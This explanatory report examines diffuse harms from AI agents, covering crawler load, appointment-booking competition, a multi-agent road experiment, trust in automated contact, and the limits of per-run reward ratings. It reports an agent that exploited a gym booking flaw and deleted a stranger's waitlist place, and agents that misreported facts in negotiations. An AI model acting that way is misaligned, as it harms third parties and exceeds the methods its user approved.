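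The drop in page views probably saves Wikimedia little on servers, because a cache could have answered most of the lost visits with little computing. The loss of readers may matter more, because some of them donate, and server logs don't record lost donations. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that about 7.7 million of Wikipedia's 1.5 billion readers donate. If donors declined in step with page views, an 8% drop would mean about 600,000 fewer donors. That is likely an overestimate, since people who wanted only one quick fact were probably less likely to donate than other readers.

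Some of the load also comes from careless crawling and would disappear if bots collected the same information more efficiently. Petrillo and Müller found that several teams at one company may each copy the same data without knowing about the others. Crawlers also request pages from Wikimedia's bug tracker and code-review site, and some ignore robots.txt, the file where a site lists pages that bots should not visit.

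Wikimedia may bear some of the blame. When The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted the article by Mueller and colleagues, an editor, HaeB, commented that considerate bots download Wikipedia's text as one large file, but that Commons media had had no such file for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the pictures had to request them one by one. Wikimedia's updated policy asked those bots to stay below 25 megabits a second. If the 144 million files average four megabytes each, which is only a guess, a bot downloading at that limit would need almost six years to copy them all.

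Mueller replied that bulk files would help researchers but might not change what companies do. Scrapers were also taking content that Wikimedia already offered in bulk, probably because their developers wanted one tool that works on every website. Bulk files would be even less useful to an agent that needs a single fact, because downloading a whole encyclopedia to find it would be far more wasteful than loading the page.

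## What happens when many agents compete for the same appointments?

Unlike a web page, a clinic appointment can go to only one person. The number of slots depends on how many doctors, driving examiners or restaurant tables there are, and extra requests don't increase it. If an agent gets its principal an earlier slot, somebody else gets a later one, unless the slot would have gone unused.

The people who lose out may not notice. Suppose 1,000 learner drivers are waiting for a test at a centre that holds 50 tests a week, so the last in line waits 20 weeks. An agent that quickly claims freed slots moves its principal from place 1,000 to place 200, which saves 16 weeks. Each of the 800 people it passes waits about three and a half hours longer, and together they lose the same 16 weeks. If all 1,000 learners use such an agent, the average wait doesn't change, because the centre still holds 50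 tests a week.

Moving one person forward can still be worthwhile. A student nurse who needs a car to reach a hospital placement may gain more from those 16 weeks than 800 other people lose. But the speed of a person's agent has little to do with how badly they need the slot.

### A stranger on a gym's waiting list

In August 2026 an agent moved its user up a queue much more crudely. A man named Andrew had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, to book a popular gym class. The agent found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of Australia's ABC broke the story, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

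Andrew then asked the agent for a better place on a waiting list. The gym's software didn't check whether users were cancelling their own bookings, so when the agent tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, it worked. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* names Anthropic as the company behind the agent and quotes the agent's message that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When Andrew asked the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't add the person back. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), cited the case as an example of goal misalignment because Andrew had not explicitly approved the method.

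This harm has one victim and comes from one bad act, which anyone reading the agent's messages can find. The gym can apologise and restore the place, and the developer can add the missing check. If the agent had instead reloaded the class page every few seconds and claimed each place as soon as someone dropped out, Andrew would still have got ahead of strangers. But the software would have allowed it, and nothing in the log would have looked wrong. Deleting someone's place is clearly worse as a single act, but fast claiming doesn't need a bug, so agents could do it every day on almost any booking site.

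### Why faster checking cancels out

A cancelled slot usually goes to whoever sees it first. Suppose two agents check a clinic's booking page at regular intervals, starting at unrelated moments. If both check once a minute, each has a 50% chance of seeing a freed slot first. If one switches to every 30 seconds, its chance rises to 75%. The other can do the same, which puts both back at 50% and leaves the clinic with twice as many requests to answer. If 1,000 agents each check once a minute and the clinic has five cancellations a day, it answers 1.44 million requests a day, or 288,000 per cancelled slot.

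A simple contest model gives a rough idea of how much people could spend competing for a slot. Suppose n people each value the slot at v, and each person's chance of getting it equals their share of all the checks. If one person spends x on checks and the others spend S between them, that person's expected gain is vx/(x + S) − x. This is greatest when vS/(x + S)² = 1. If everyone is alike, S = (n − 1)x, so each person spends v(n − 1)/n² and the group spends v(n − 1)/n. With ten people and a slot worth £100, each person spends £9 and the group spends £90. Each has a one in ten chance of getting the slot, the same as if nobody had spent anything.

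In the model, the total people spend on checks doesn't depend on the price of each one. If the price falls by nine-tenths, they make ten times as many checks, and the clinic has to answer them all. Real users won't do this calculation, and many will stop long before they have spent £9. But the model still gives a reason to expect traffic to grow as agents get cheaper, even if the clinic sees the same number of patients.

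Agents may also all act in the same second. If 10,000 agents each try to book one of 500 new slots and their requests are spread over an hour, the site gets about three requests a second. If every agent has the release time, the site may get all 10,000 requests in the first second. The site could go down, and if it stays up, anyone filling in the form by hand will probably find no slots left.

Holding spare appointments also wastes capacity. Suppose 20 patients' agents each book three appointments, then cancel two of them the evening before. The clinic then has to refill 40 appointments at a few hours' notice. If a quarter of those stay empty, it loses ten of the 60 appointments, even though all 20 patients turn up. Agents are less likely than people to forget to cancel their spares, but they make holding spares so easy that many more people might do it.

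### Booking bots and British driving tests

People were using simpler bots to compete for appointments long before they had AI agents. One well-documented case is the British driving test. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) describes two kinds of business that arose from the shortage of tests. Cancellation checkers use bots to watch for freed slots, then alert the learner or try to change the booking. Resellers take slots using learners' licence numbers, sometimes without the learner's knowledge, and swap them to buyers. A weekday test costs £62, but some learners reported paying up to £500. In a consultation by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the test, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers said they had used one. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, so the true share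 may be lower.

DVSA's booking system received about 10 million web requests a day in September 2024 and about 50 million a year later, with more than 94 million on the busiest day. DVSA provides around 5,400 tests a day on average, so 50 million requests is more than 9,000 per test. Some of those requests came from people, and loading one page can take several requests, but the number of people wanting a test can't have grown fivefold in a year. Bot developers got around one important anti-bot measure within a day.

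Instructors and businesses swapped 39,000 tests between learners in 2019 and 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Some of these swaps were legitimate, since an instructor might give an early slot to the pupil who is most ready.

DVSA allows only one booking per licence at a time, but many learners took whatever slot they could find and tried to move it later. Learners with a test booked at Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away, compared with 13 kilometres for West Wickham in London. Some learners booked before their first lesson. These are sensible responses to a wait of nearly 24 weeks, but each one takes a slot that could have let somebody else take the test sooner.

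DVSA estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million driving tests. Theory test passes, which a learner needs before booking, were 43% higher in 2024–25 than in 2019–20, and by September 2025 DVSA had only 83 more examiners than in February 2021. These pressures, not bots, created the shortage. According to the National Audit Office, the shortage attracted resellers, whose bookings may then have inflated apparent demand. DVSA can't tell which bookings bots made, so nobody knows how much they lengthened waits.

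The results of a crackdown in 2026 are also hard to interpret. The new rules, set out in *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*, make it illegal to book a test for someone else. DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) reports that the share of appointments still available to book rose from 7.7% at the end of March to 11.8% at the end of July. But the median time between booking a test and taking it also rose, from 9.0 weeks to 11.1. DVSA had expected this, because it had closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests.

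Those unofficial ways had evidently been getting some people early tests. It is less clear whether other learners gained when they closed, because DVSA was also adding examiners and overtime, and it conducted a record 197,295 tests in July. Jervis, in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, reported in October that DVSA had conducted about 2.16 million tests over the previous year. The 20 weeks in that headline isn't comparable with the median, because DVSA's usual measure is the first week in which at least a tenth of the slots are still free.

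Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI agents, such as how many appointments they book, how often they check for cancellations, how many slots they hold and drop, or how much longer other people wait as a result. The driving-test figures show what simple bots could do to one old booking system. An agent gives anyone the same ability without the £500 fee. That might put resellers out of business, which would be good for learners, but agents would still keep checking for cancellations, and learners without one would wait longest.

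### Fifty copies and two roads

The agents discussed so far could all have run on different models. The two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues tested agents that were all copies of one model. It was a congestion game, in which the value of each choice depends on how many others make it.

If n of N commuters take a road, the journey takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. It takes 60 minutes when the commuters split evenly, and nearly 100 when almost everyone takes the same road. Let p be the share on the first road. The mean journey is then

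p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80(p² + (1 − p)²).

Since p² + (1 − p)² equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², this simplifies to 60 + 160(p − ½)². An even split is best for the group, and the added harm from an uneven split grows with the square of p's distance from ½.

The researchers used 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each day, each agent saw the rules, its own roads and journey times from the last five days, and a traffic broadcast. The instructions told all of them to consider how others might react to the same information. There were four versions of the broadcast, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

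| Daily broadcast | Median journey | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 min | Almost every agent changed road every day |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 min | About two-thirds changed road each day |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min | The agents stayed close to an even split |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 min | About 96% used the same road |

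Agents choosing by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than any of these. The warning led most agents to avoid the emptier road, apparently because they expected others to rush to it, so the next day's broadcast recommended the same road again. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and would have taken 26.4 if it alone had switched. Hardly any switched, and all ten groups were still stuck in runs extended to 100 days.

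The agents failed because they predicted one another badly, not because they were selfish. A driver on a road with n users spends 20 + 80n/N minutes on it, which is the private cost, and adds a total of 80(n − 1)/N minutes to the other users' journeys, which is the gap between social and private cost. The 47th driver on the crowded road spends 95.2 minutes and adds 73.6 to the others' journeys, while the fourth driver on the other road spends 26.4 and adds 4.8. By switching roads, the 47th driver would save 68.8 minutes and save everyone else a total of 68.8, so even an agent that cared only about its own journey should have switched.

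### What happened when people joined in

People handled the warning much better than the GPT agents did. In twelve groups of 20, people averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and the two tendencies roughly balanced. Among 100 GPT agents that got the warning, 98 avoided the recommended road more than 90% of the time.

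The researchers then put people and agents together in 24 groups of 20, all with the tip and the warning. The mean journeys were:

| Agents in the group | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, which kept the group average down. With 15 agents, the five people had journeys little more than half as long as the agents'. If those agents had been acting for real users, the users who delegated the choice would have had the longer journeys. With booking bots, the people who don't delegate are at a disadvantage, because bots book faster and appointments go to whoever books first.

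The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The warning also pushed them away from the recommended road, but it added only about three and five minutes, respectively, to their mean journeys, and none of their groups got stuck. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered reduced its average journey under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning doesn't reliably prevent the problem, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in every run even without the warning and averaged 92.4 minutes.

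Giving the agents different information shortened their journeys. The typical journey took 65 minutes when 5 of 20 GPT agents got the warning and the rest saw yesterday's times, compared with 71 minutes when none got the warning and 95 when all did. A later section discusses whether developers can train models to allow for their own copies.

### From roads to bookings

The formula for the mean journey doesn't carry over to appointments, because a full clinic turns people away instead of slowing everyone down as a crowded road does. If 50 agents try to book 20 appointments, at most 20 patients will be seen, however the agents are spread out. But agents might still crowd into the same choice. Suppose two clinics have 20 appointments each and a health website says the second is likely to be busy. If 40 agents all try the first clinic, 20 patients go without while 20 appointments at the second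 stay empty.

The road game also leaves out speed and persistence. Each commuter makes one journey a day and chooses only which road to take. When drivers split evenly, each adds 38.4 minutes to other people's journeys, but would add about as much on the other road. An agent looking for an appointment can also decide whether to ask at all, how often to check and how many slots to hold. Restraint in these decisions would reduce the burden on others, but the principal has little reason to want it. The road game may therefore understate the problem for bookings. It may also overstate it, because the instructions encouraged the agents to second-guess one another, and real users may give their agents very different preferences about time and place.

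People also try to book at the same time when they share a belief about when appointments appear. DVSA found that many learners thought it released all its appointments at 6am on Mondays, which caused large queues for the booking service. According to the National Audit Office, most appointments are released then, but others appear throughout the week. DVSA published guidance in August to explain this. Copies of one model that read the guidance might spread out, or they might all settle on the same new time.

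*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (November 2026) describes an experiment closer to a booking system. Each agent has a job to finish before a deadline, each service can take only a limited number of jobs per time slot, and a lottery decides which requests are accepted. In one version, the instructions explain that one service always has two places, while the number at the other may increase from none to six. The agents left capacity unused despite shared evidence that it had increased. Similarly, a clinic's added Saturday appointments could go unfilled if every patient's agent assumes they are already taken.

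The agents that Johnson studied erred in the opposite direction. Each decided whether to request a scarce resource without knowing its capacity or the number of competitors. Letting the agents learn from their own results made overload more likely. Both experiments are artificial, and a real booking site could at least tell agents how many slots are free.

### When an agent's booking helps

An agent that fills a slot that would otherwise have stayed empty takes nothing from anyone. In 2024–25, learners cancelled 84,901 driving tests through the booking system. DVSA doesn't know how many of those slots other learners took, but the later a test was cancelled, the less likely it is that anyone took the slot. If all the slots had gone unused and agents could have filled every one, faster rebooking would have gained DVSA a little over two weeks' worth of tests. The real gain would have been smaller,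 and a few agents watching for cancellations would probably achieve most of it. The thousandth agent would fill almost no extra slots but would add as many requests as the first.

Agents could also help by cancelling sooner. Another 52,054 tests went unused that year because the learner didn't turn up, and DVSA can't resell a test on the day. An agent that knows its principal has changed plans could easily free the slot a week earlier for another learner.

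The strongest case for agents may be that they help people who can't spend a morning on the phone. KFF Health News describes how Marissa Moore, an investor, phoned five doctors' offices to book a visit and each time reached an outside call handler who knew nothing about the doctors or when they were free. Somebody who works shifts, or who finds phone calls difficult, may give up. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents deserve different treatment from older bots because they can act for an ordinary user much as the user would, and save that person a lot of time. An agent that gets such a person an appointment pushes somebody else back, but it may also correct an unfairness, since booking by phone favours people with free mornings and patience.

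Rules that keep bots out can also exclude these people. After DVSA required learners to book their own tests, driving instructors pointed out that some learners who need additional support would struggle. DVSA now plans to build and test a way for them to appoint someone to handle their booking.

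## Does automated contact reduce trust, and how could that be measured?

To fill a cancelled appointment at short notice, a clinic often has to phone the next patient, who may not recognise the number. Whether the slot gets used then depends on trust. Trust here means a recipient's willingness to answer an unknown caller, read a stranger's email or take a tailored letter as a sign of effort. This is narrower than a person's opinion of AI, and researchers can measure it by counting what people do.

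Less trust is harmful when recipients can't tell which contacts deserve an answer and start ignoring the good ones too. It can also help, since someone who ignores a fraudster is better off.

### Why cheap messages lose their meaning

Readers judge a message partly by its content and partly by how much effort it took to send. Suppose a reply is worth more to a sincere sender than to an opportunist who writes to everybody. Each will write a tailored message only if the expected value of a reply exceeds the effort of writing. If the effort deters only opportunists, a tailored message is good evidence of sincerity. Economists call this costly signalling and usually trace it to Michael Spence's 1973 work, in which abler workers find the signal easier to produce. When the effort falls to almost nothing, both kinds of sender write tailored messages, so the sincere sender saves some effort but loses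 a way to stand out.

For example, suppose an editor gets 20 sincere pitches and 180 opportunistic ones a month. Tailoring takes half an hour, so 80% of the sincere senders do it but only 5% of the opportunists. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a tailored pitch is sincere is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

Reading a pitch takes two minutes, and a sincere one saves the editor 40 minutes of looking for material. Reading is therefore worthwhile if more than 2/40, or 5%, of the pitches are sincere. AI then makes tailoring free, and later the opportunists start sending more:

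| Situation | Tailored pitches | Share sincere | Net gain from reading them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring takes half an hour | 25 | 64% | 590 minutes |
| AI tailors every pitch | 200 | 10% | 400 minutes |
| Opportunists also send 780 pitches instead of 180 | 800 | 2.5% | −800 minutes |

At first, the editor deletes the 175 generic pitches unread, because only 2.3% of them are sincere. When AI tailors every pitch, sincere senders briefly do better, since the editor reads all 20 of their pitches instead of 16. But once the opportunists send more, the editor does best to ignore every pitch. Sincere senders then get no answers, even though they write as well as before. Adding up reading time would miss this harm, because the editor no longer reads any pitches.

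Trust lost this way may also be slow to return, because an editor who has stopped opening pitches cannot notice if the opportunists give up. But real editors have other information, such as a familiar name or a recommendation, so they may rely more on that instead of ignoring everyone.

### What employers stopped learning from job applications

The best measurements come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs. Each applicant submits a price and a short written proposal. They had an AI model score the proposals on nine criteria, with double weight on the five that measured how well a proposal fitted the specific job.

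Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it was worth $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out by then, so the value of each extra point fell more steeply, from about $9.20 to $3.30. Employers had good reason to give scores less weight, because higher scores no longer reliably reflected more effort. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, but among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, more time went with lower scores.

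Applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Judging by clicks, employers considered about 12 applications per job before the increase and 17 after it, so they considered more applications but a smaller share of the total.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid lower prices, but workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%. The simulation is more extreme than the real market as of 2024, when employers still put some value on a good proposal.

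A comparison of years before and after ChatGPT could also reflect other changes, such as the growing share of applications from newcomers. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers a shorter period on the same platform, the eight months around the unannounced launch of the platform's AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback from the employer fell by 52%. The drop began in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. The correlation also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, as expected from the signalling argument, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not have caused the whole drop.

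Cui and colleagues found that callbacks became 22% more strongly correlated with workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs. They found no change in total hiring or wages, but relying more on reputation hurts anyone who hasn't had a first job yet. If email recipients react the same way, strangers with something worthwhile to say will lose the most.

Other experiments suggest that the damage may be smaller or partly reversible. Columbia Business School describes work by Bo Cowgill and co-authors in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to pick out skilled candidates by only 4–9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written by people. All these studies test the effects of AI making writing easier for people, but not the effects of agents also deciding whom to write to.

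### How many people still answer unknown callers?

Unwanted phone calls have had more time to reduce trust. When YouGov (2025) asked 6,315 British adults whether they would typically answer a call from an unknown number, 28% said yes and 69% said no. *Over 40% of people never do this. What is it?* (102.9 The Hog) describes an American poll in which 42% never answered such calls and another 34% rarely did. The questions and countries differ, so these figures don't form a trend.

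Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked people the same questions in August 2022 and early 2024. The share very unlikely to answer an unrecognised British mobile number was 25% the first time and 28% the second (*Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages*, 2024). That change is close to the smallest a survey of about 2,000 people can detect. Roughly seven in ten of those who left some mobile calls unanswered said they wanted to avoid marketing, spam or suspicious callers. This supports the idea that unwanted calls reduce trust, although people's explanations of their own habits aren't always accurate.

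Screening unknown numbers also blocks honest callers. PPC Land reports that in a survey by Cloaked, a privacy company, 66% of Americans said they had missed an important call this way. A third had missed one from a healthcare provider. Cloaked benefits from public worry about phone numbers, so the true figures may be lower.

None of this shows that AI agents are to blame, because people who expect fraud have a good reason not to answer the phone even if no agent ever calls them. *Robocalls* (2026) reports that automated calls in the United States reached a six-year high in 2025, and that Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud that year. In June 2026, AP-NORC reported that 58 percent of American adults say they encounter suspected scams every day (*Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026).

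### Do people respond differently to AI?

Automated contact often reduces trust when people know it is automated. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. According to the University of Michigan, people judged the sender more harshly if they knew that AI had written the message. When they weren't told who wrote it, they mostly assumed a person had, even if they used AI for their own writing. So the easy availability of AI writing doesn't automatically make people suspicious, at least of personal messages.

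Suspicion may grow once people know that some messages come from AI and can't tell which. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) calls this the "Replicant Effect", in which readers trust AI-written text less when they believe it is mixed with human writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an early experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less if their profiles carried an AI label, although humans had written every profile. A false suspicion can therefore hurt an honest writer. But the same paper cites a larger, later experiment in which AI labels did not significantly affect how credible people found various kinds of content.

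Studies of actual replies have had mixed results. In *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent 16,880 work emails, some of which GPT-5 had rewritten. The rewriting changed the emails' tone but had no direct effect on how often recipients opened or answered them. Work email often goes to people who already know the sender, so the study is a weak test of trust in strangers.

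Companies that sell outreach have figures for cold emails, but their samples are hard to check. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, gives reply rates of 4.1% for AI-written emails and 5.2% for human ones. Pin, a recruiting company, found that emails typed by recruiters got about 2.5 times as many replies as its AI emails. Pin's AI reply rate held steady while its volume grew more than a hundredfold, which is evidence against a rapid collapse of trust, but Pin is only one of many senders, and better models may have hidden a decline in trust.

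Phone calls from agents are about to become much more common. On 17 November 2026, Google announced that its Gemini assistant can phone businesses for users, free in six countries. In *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, Rosenberg (2026) admits to almost hanging up on a caller whose voice was a little too polite. It is too early to know whether shops will hang up on agents, or on people they mistake for agents.

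### Why the damage may be limited

Spam posed a similar threat to email until providers learned to identify and block the senders, according to Troy University's *Robocalls make cell users fear answering the phone*. It cites an older Google estimate that spam made up less than 0.1% of Gmail users' mail. Phone companies have had less success, partly because callers can fake their numbers. Agents that write individual messages from ordinary accounts may be harder to filter than bulk spam, but filters can also improve.

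Disclosure could help recipients tell automated messages from human ones. If every agent identified itself, an unlabeled message would again be evidence of human effort. But disclosure puts the sender at a disadvantage, while the benefit goes mostly to others. *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, reports a fundraising experiment in which letters that AI had written or edited raised donations, but the increase disappeared when the letters disclosed the AI's involvement. Charities therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

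Telling people they're talking to an AI doesn't always put them off. *AI Customer Service* (2026) reports on 450,000 calls to AI receptionists, in which callers hung up less often when the greeting mentioned the AI. Upfirst, the company that published the data, didn't assign the greetings at random, and these customers had chosen to call.

Some recipients also welcome useful agents, like the philosopher who paid an iLands agent for its work. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 Americans in which about 85% said they would probably accept an automated customer service system that solved nine problems out of ten. A restaurant may likewise accept an agent that reliably brings in diners. If most agents that phone are calling for a real customer, they could raise the share of unknown calls worth answering.

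### A study that could measure the effect

Surveys can't establish whether automated contact reduces trust, because almost everyone already gets unwanted messages and there is no group that doesn't get them to compare against. Trust also changes slowly, and fraud may be rising at the same time, which could itself reduce trust.

A randomised trial could avoid these problems by blocking agents' messages to some people. Suppose an email service recruits a large number of workplaces and blocks agents' unsolicited emails for everyone in some, half the staff in others, and nobody in the rest. Over the next six months, all the staff occasionally get a genuine, useful email from a stranger, such as a question from a possible customer, and the researchers count how many people open and answer these emails. Fraud and news stories should affect all the groups about equally, so a higher reply rate among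 the protected staff would be evidence that agents' emails had been reducing trust.

The workplaces where only half the staff are protected would show whether the effects spread to colleagues. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, a study of America's Do Not Call list, found that a 1% rise in early registrations was associated with a 3.1% rise in later ones, possibly because telemarketers turned to people who hadn't registered. Varying the amount of contact matters too, because a trial with only one level might miss a turning point. When Kling and Stratmann tested automated calls that encouraged people to vote, a few extra calls increased the effect on turnout but many extra calls reduced it.

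In another group of workplaces, the service could hold back an equal number of human-written pitches to test whether it matters that an agent wrote the email. After six months it would let all the emails through again, and the researchers would keep measuring replies to see how fast trust changes.

The trial would have to be large. By a standard approximation, each group needs 16p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the usual reply rate and d is the smallest change worth detecting. Detecting a two-percentage-point change from a usual reply rate of 20% would take about 6,400 people per group, and more in practice because colleagues tend to behave alike. The service would also have to recognise agents' emails, which would be easier if agents had verified identities. Missed emails would make the effect look smaller. Participants would have to consent, and knowing about the study might make them read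 strangers' emails more carefully.

For phone calls, Google's launch allows a cheaper but weaker test. The free service is available in Canada but not in Britain. Suppose the share of calls from unknown numbers that businesses answer falls from 70% to 64% in Canada and from 68% to 66% in Britain. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, four percentage points. A rise in scam calls only in Canada could account for some of that difference. Researchers could check by setting up unused phone lines in both countries and counting the calls that arrive, as Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues (2020) did with up to 66,606 lines over 11 months.

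## Why can ratings of single interactions not register these harms?

The trial described above compares groups of people over months, but a developer training an agent usually has only the record of each run and a judgement of it. Even a careful, honest and correct judgement of one run may give no information about the combined effect of a million similar runs.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

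Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for a run y in response to a request x, and let y′ be another run for the same request. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula given earlier for a judge's choice between two outputs by treating the judge as noisy. The judge perceives each run's value as its true score, r(x, y) or r(x, y′), plus a random error, and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking y is

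exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. When developers then train the agent to raise r(x, y), they usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Ratings from ordinary users fit the same notation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people left on messages from Meta's chatbot. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the reply, and whether the user had left a heart.

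Another AI model with a checklist often judges an agent's work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that decide whether a run meets each item on such a list, for example whether a spreadsheet's formulas work or whether the agent sent an email. Developers can use the grade as the reward. When a task has a clear right answer, a program can grade the work, for example by running tests on the agent's code.

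The checklists mostly concern the user's task. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each task, with every item under one of four headings: completing the task, choosing suitable tools, relying on what the tools returned, and giving the tools correct inputs. An agent that emailed ten removal firms with the right date and address could get full marks under all four.

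### The person harmed does not give the rating

In the removal errand, the customer or somebody standing in for the customer gives the rating. The firms receive the emails but don't rate the interaction. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also includes its effects on everyone else, including externalities. A customer's rating is evidence only about direct alignment.

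An agent can please its user in ways that hurt the other side. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports 11,200 negotiations between agents across seven games and eight models. Parties whose agents had a user present got 13.7% higher payouts on average. Those agents also bargained more aggressively and could misreport facts to the other side more often. The experiment didn't involve training on ratings, but a user who sees only a better deal will presumably rate it highly.

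Better judges can correct part of this problem. A developer could pay people at removal firms to rate the emails, or tell an AI judge to read each one as its recipient would. Either could mark down an email that was rude, misleading or irrelevant. But the removal enquiry is polite and genuine, and it might lead to a job. A firm that rated it fairly would probably say it was welcome, so adding the recipient's rating could make the agent send more.

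### Small effects disappear in the noise

Even a judge who minds an extra email may mind it too little for anyone to notice. Let y and y′ be the same run, except that y′ includes one needless email, and let d be the true score of y minus that of y′. The judge prefers y with probability σ(d), which is about ½ + d/4 for small d because the slope of σ at zero is ¼.

Over m comparisons, the share of judges who prefer y varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m). A common test for a real preference is that the share lies at least two standard deviations from ½. The expected share passes that test when

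d/4 ≥ 2 × 1/(2√m) = 1/√m, which means m ≥ 16/d².

| True difference d | Chance that the judge picks the better run | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 16 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 160,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.025% | 16 million |

In the last row, the judges would pick the better run about 8,004,000 times out of 16 million, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The count would still be less than two standard deviations above an even split about half the time. Reaching that threshold 80% of the time would take about 31 million comparisons.

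The score has no natural unit, but if a difference of 1 stands for an hour of someone's time, a difference of 0.001 stands for 3.6 seconds, roughly the time it takes to delete a generic advert.

Published datasets are much smaller than this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives about a million preference pairs for Tülu 3, an openly documented model. At best, the smallest difference a million comparisons can reveal is 0.004. If only one pair in a hundred involves sending an email, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.04, or nearly two and a half minutes on the same scale.

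User ratings have the same problem. Han and colleagues found that users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. Detecting a 1% relative fall in that rate would require about 160 million messages in each group, by the approximation used for the email trial.

A large provider could collect that many comparisons, so noise is a problem of cost. Better judges reduce the noise but don't eliminate it. The two investment bankers who marked each checklist item for Dücker and colleagues still disagreed on about 8% of the items. But extra comparisons help only if the judges care about the effect. If they give no weight to three seconds of a stranger's time, d is zero and the effect can't be detected with any number of comparisons.

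### The record does not contain the number of similar acts

Suppose a developer has solved both problems. The judges include people from removal firms, they weigh everyone's time equally, and there are enough of them for their errors to cancel out. Let n be the number of similar enquiries that season and h(n) the harm that one more enquiry adds. The right score for a run is v(x, y) − h(n), where v is everything good or bad about the run apart from the crowding it adds.

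Ten people might use such an agent in one season and a million in another. A run from each season could contain the same request, ten emails and replies, word for word. The reward model receives only x and y, so it must give both runs the same score, although h(n) may be negligible in one season and large in the other. At best, it can subtract an average of h(n), which is too much in the quiet season and too little in the busy one. Adding more judges makes that average more precise, but even better judges can't tell the two seasons apart, because they read the same record.

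This problem is structural because the score depends only on the interaction being rated. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a milder version, in which judges can't see everything relevant, so no score based only on what they see can capture how good the behaviour was. In their example, people rated flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead. They class the problem as tractable, and a second camera might well have solved it there. For diffuse harm, the missing information is about other runs, many of which haven't happened yet when the judge gives the rating.

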